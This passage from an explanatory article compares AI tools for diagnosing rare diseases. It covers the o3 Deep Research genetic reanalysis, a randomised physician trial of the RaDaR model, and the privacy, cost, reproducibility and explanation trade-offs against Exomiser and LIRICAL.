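Some of the answers would have been hard to get from a ranked list of genes. In one child with early psychosis, the model flagged a run of low-quality readings on chromosome 22, linked them to the child's heart, immune and developmental problems, and suggested a deletion associated with DiGeorge syndrome. The deletion was not in the variant table, but further sequencing confirmed it. In another patient, the model proposed that two genes, *LAMA2* and *FOXP1*, together explained the muscle and developmental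 problems, although the prompt had asked for a single cause.

One of the 18 patients, Kyra, was 28 and had been ill since she was nine. Her disease, a form of myofibrillar myopathy, is incurable, but she told ABC News that the diagnosis had brought clarity and closure (*AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty*, 2026).

The researchers did not measure how many false leads the experts had to read to make the 18 diagnoses, or how long this took. If the model proposed something for every patient, the experts reviewed about 20 unsuccessful cases for each successful one, or 33 for each new diagnosis. The model's self-reported confidence scores may have helped them choose where to start. In the solved cases, these scores averaged 85.6 out of 100 when the model was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or gave no answer.

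The biggest gap is that OpenAI does not report a new Exomiser run on the same 376 patients with up-to-date disease data, so nobody knows how many of the 18 the software would have found. It might have found several, especially where the variant was already in a public database. In 2015, *Computational evaluation of exome sequence data using human and model organism phenotypes* reported that Exomiser had led to diagnoses for 2 of 21 patients whom doctors had been unable to diagnose. It ranked the causal genes first out of 107 and 221 candidates. In 2025, *An optimized variant prioritization process for rare disease* set out recommended Exomiser settings, which the Undiagnosed Diseases Network now uses to reanalyse its patients.

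The comparison would take little work because the team already has the HPO terms and variants. It would also have to include newer language models, because o3 Deep Research dates from 2025 and OpenAI notes that the study did not test the company's later models.

### A randomised trial with physicians

The other June 2026 study tested whether physicians diagnose better with a model's help. Chen and colleagues built RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter model, by training a general reasoning model on 49,170 published case reports and 104,666 artificial cases. They recruited 84 physicians from 28 Chinese hospitals through social media. The physicians worked in paediatrics, internal medicine or neurology and had a median of four years' experience.

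The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of two groups. One could use the internet but no language models, and the other could use the internet and RaDaR. Each physician received five cases from their own specialty, drawn from a pool of 50 at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. The records stopped before the diagnosis or any test that would settle it. The physicians diagnosed each case first unaided and then with the help available to their group.

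The primary outcome was the share of the five cases that a physician diagnosed correctly. Two reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers, counting both exact and closely related diagnoses as correct. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who finished | 40 | 36 |
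| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Average time per case | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Wrong diagnoses | 144 of 200 | 91 of 180 |
| Wrong diagnoses held with high confidence | 39 of 200 | 60 of 180 |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points over internet search (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7). That is about one more correct diagnosis for every five patients, in the same amount of time.

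The analysis excludes eight physicians who dropped out. If the researchers assigned 42 physicians to each group, as planned, six of the eight were in the RaDaR group. Even if those six had got every case wrong and the other two had got every case right, the RaDaR group would still lead by 42% to 31%.

The last row of the table is more worrying. Physicians with RaDaR made fewer mistakes, but they were confident in 66% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27% in the other group. As a result, they gave a confidently wrong diagnosis in a third of all their cases, compared with a fifth for the others. A doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis may stop looking or start the wrong treatment, when doubt would probably have led them to order another test or ask a colleague. Chen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they did not measure harm to patients, since the patients already had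 their diagnoses. They also do not report how often a wrong suggestion replaced a correct first answer, although their data should show this because every physician diagnosed every case twice.

The control group could not use any language model, so the trial shows that RaDaR is better than a search engine, but not that it is better than GPT-5 or any other general model a doctor might use. The trial did not include Exomiser either. Every case was a rare disease, so the trial could not test whether using RaDaR would lead physicians to misdiagnose patients with common diseases.

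Chen and colleagues also estimated how much time RaDaR might save. They took 113 patients whose rare disease had gone unrecognised for at least one visit, and gave the model each patient's records as they stood at every visit. In 61% of cases, RaDaR listed the right disease before any doctor had recorded a suspicion of it. The average lead was 1.9 months. These patients had waited an average of 46 months in total, including 40 months before they reached the study hospitals, so a tool like this might save more time at a local clinic. However, the model could list up to ten diseases at each visit, and the researchers did not count the tests that doctors might have ordered to rule out the incorrect ones.

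For one patient, RaDaR suggested a disease that standard genetic testing had missed. The patient had a 16-year history of fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body, and an exome test on blood had found nothing. At the first visit, the model proposed an overgrowth disorder caused by variants in *PIK3CA*, which are often present only in the affected tissue. Doctors thought of the disorder at the fourth visit, and a biopsy several months later supported it.

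### What each tool demands of a hospital

A hospital choosing between these tools has to consider more than accuracy:

| | Exomiser or LIRICAL | Model hosted by a company | Model run by the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | – | o3 Deep Research | RaDaR, Meditron3-70B |
| Input | HPO terms, with or without variants | Notes, HPO terms, variant tables | Notes or HPO terms |
| Where patient data go | Stay in the hospital | To an outside service | Stay in the hospital |
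| Same result a year later | Yes, with the same version and data | Not guaranteed | Likely, with the same model and settings |
| Hardware | An ordinary computer or server | None | Graphics processors |
| Explanation | Scores based on annotations and variants | Written reasoning, sometimes with links | Written reasoning |

The main burden of using phenotype-based software is coding the findings, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as labour-intensive and hard to scale. Language models can read notes directly, and RaDaR did much better with full records than with extracted terms. But using a language model does not always remove the need for coding. The Boston team gave o3 Deep Research coded HPO terms and relied on other software to find and filter the variants.

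Privacy is a bigger obstacle for genetic data than for a list of symptoms, because a genome can identify a person even without a name. Reese and colleagues left genetic data out of their benchmark and note that using it for real patients would need extra privacy measures. The Boston team removed identifying details and kept protected health information inside approved systems. A hospital that cannot send records to a company can run an open model itself, but the equipment is expensive. Reese and colleagues ran the Meditron models on a machine with four high-end graphics processors.

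Results are hardest to reproduce when a system depends on outside services. When Chen and colleagues tried to run DeepRare in May 2026, PubCaseFinder was temporarily unavailable, so they had to leave it out. They could search for similar patients only in the case data that DeepRare's developers had released. OpenAI recommends keeping dated versions of prompts and a log of what the model did, which would let a laboratory reconstruct how the model reached an answer. A new run could still give a different answer, because the model and the web pages it reads can change.

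No study here gives a full cost per diagnosis. o3 Deep Research took about six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News, so all 376 cases would take roughly 40 to 60 hours of computing if run one at a time. The experts' time probably costs far more, because two people have to review each candidate and a laboratory has to confirm the promising ones. A cheap tool that produces many false leads could therefore cost more overall than a slower one that produces few.

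Explanations can reduce this work if they are accurate. LIRICAL users can see how much each finding contributed and look up the annotation behind it. A language model's explanation is easier to read but can contain invented facts. For the Riyadh families, GPT-4 supported the gene *SMPD3* by linking it to Legg-Perthes disease, a hip disorder that the patient had, but Kafkas and colleagues could find no such link. GPT-4 also invented a "TOR3A syndrome", possibly by confusing *TOR3A* with *TOR1A*, a related gene that causes a movement disorder.

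Most of GPT-4's explanations were true, scoring an average of 3.8 out of 5 for truthfulness, but they averaged only 2.1 for relevance to the patient. In the 2023 version of the study, Kafkas and colleagues also found no clear relationship between how good an explanation was and how plausible the gene was. A doctor who chose the gene with the best explanation would therefore not necessarily choose the most plausible one.
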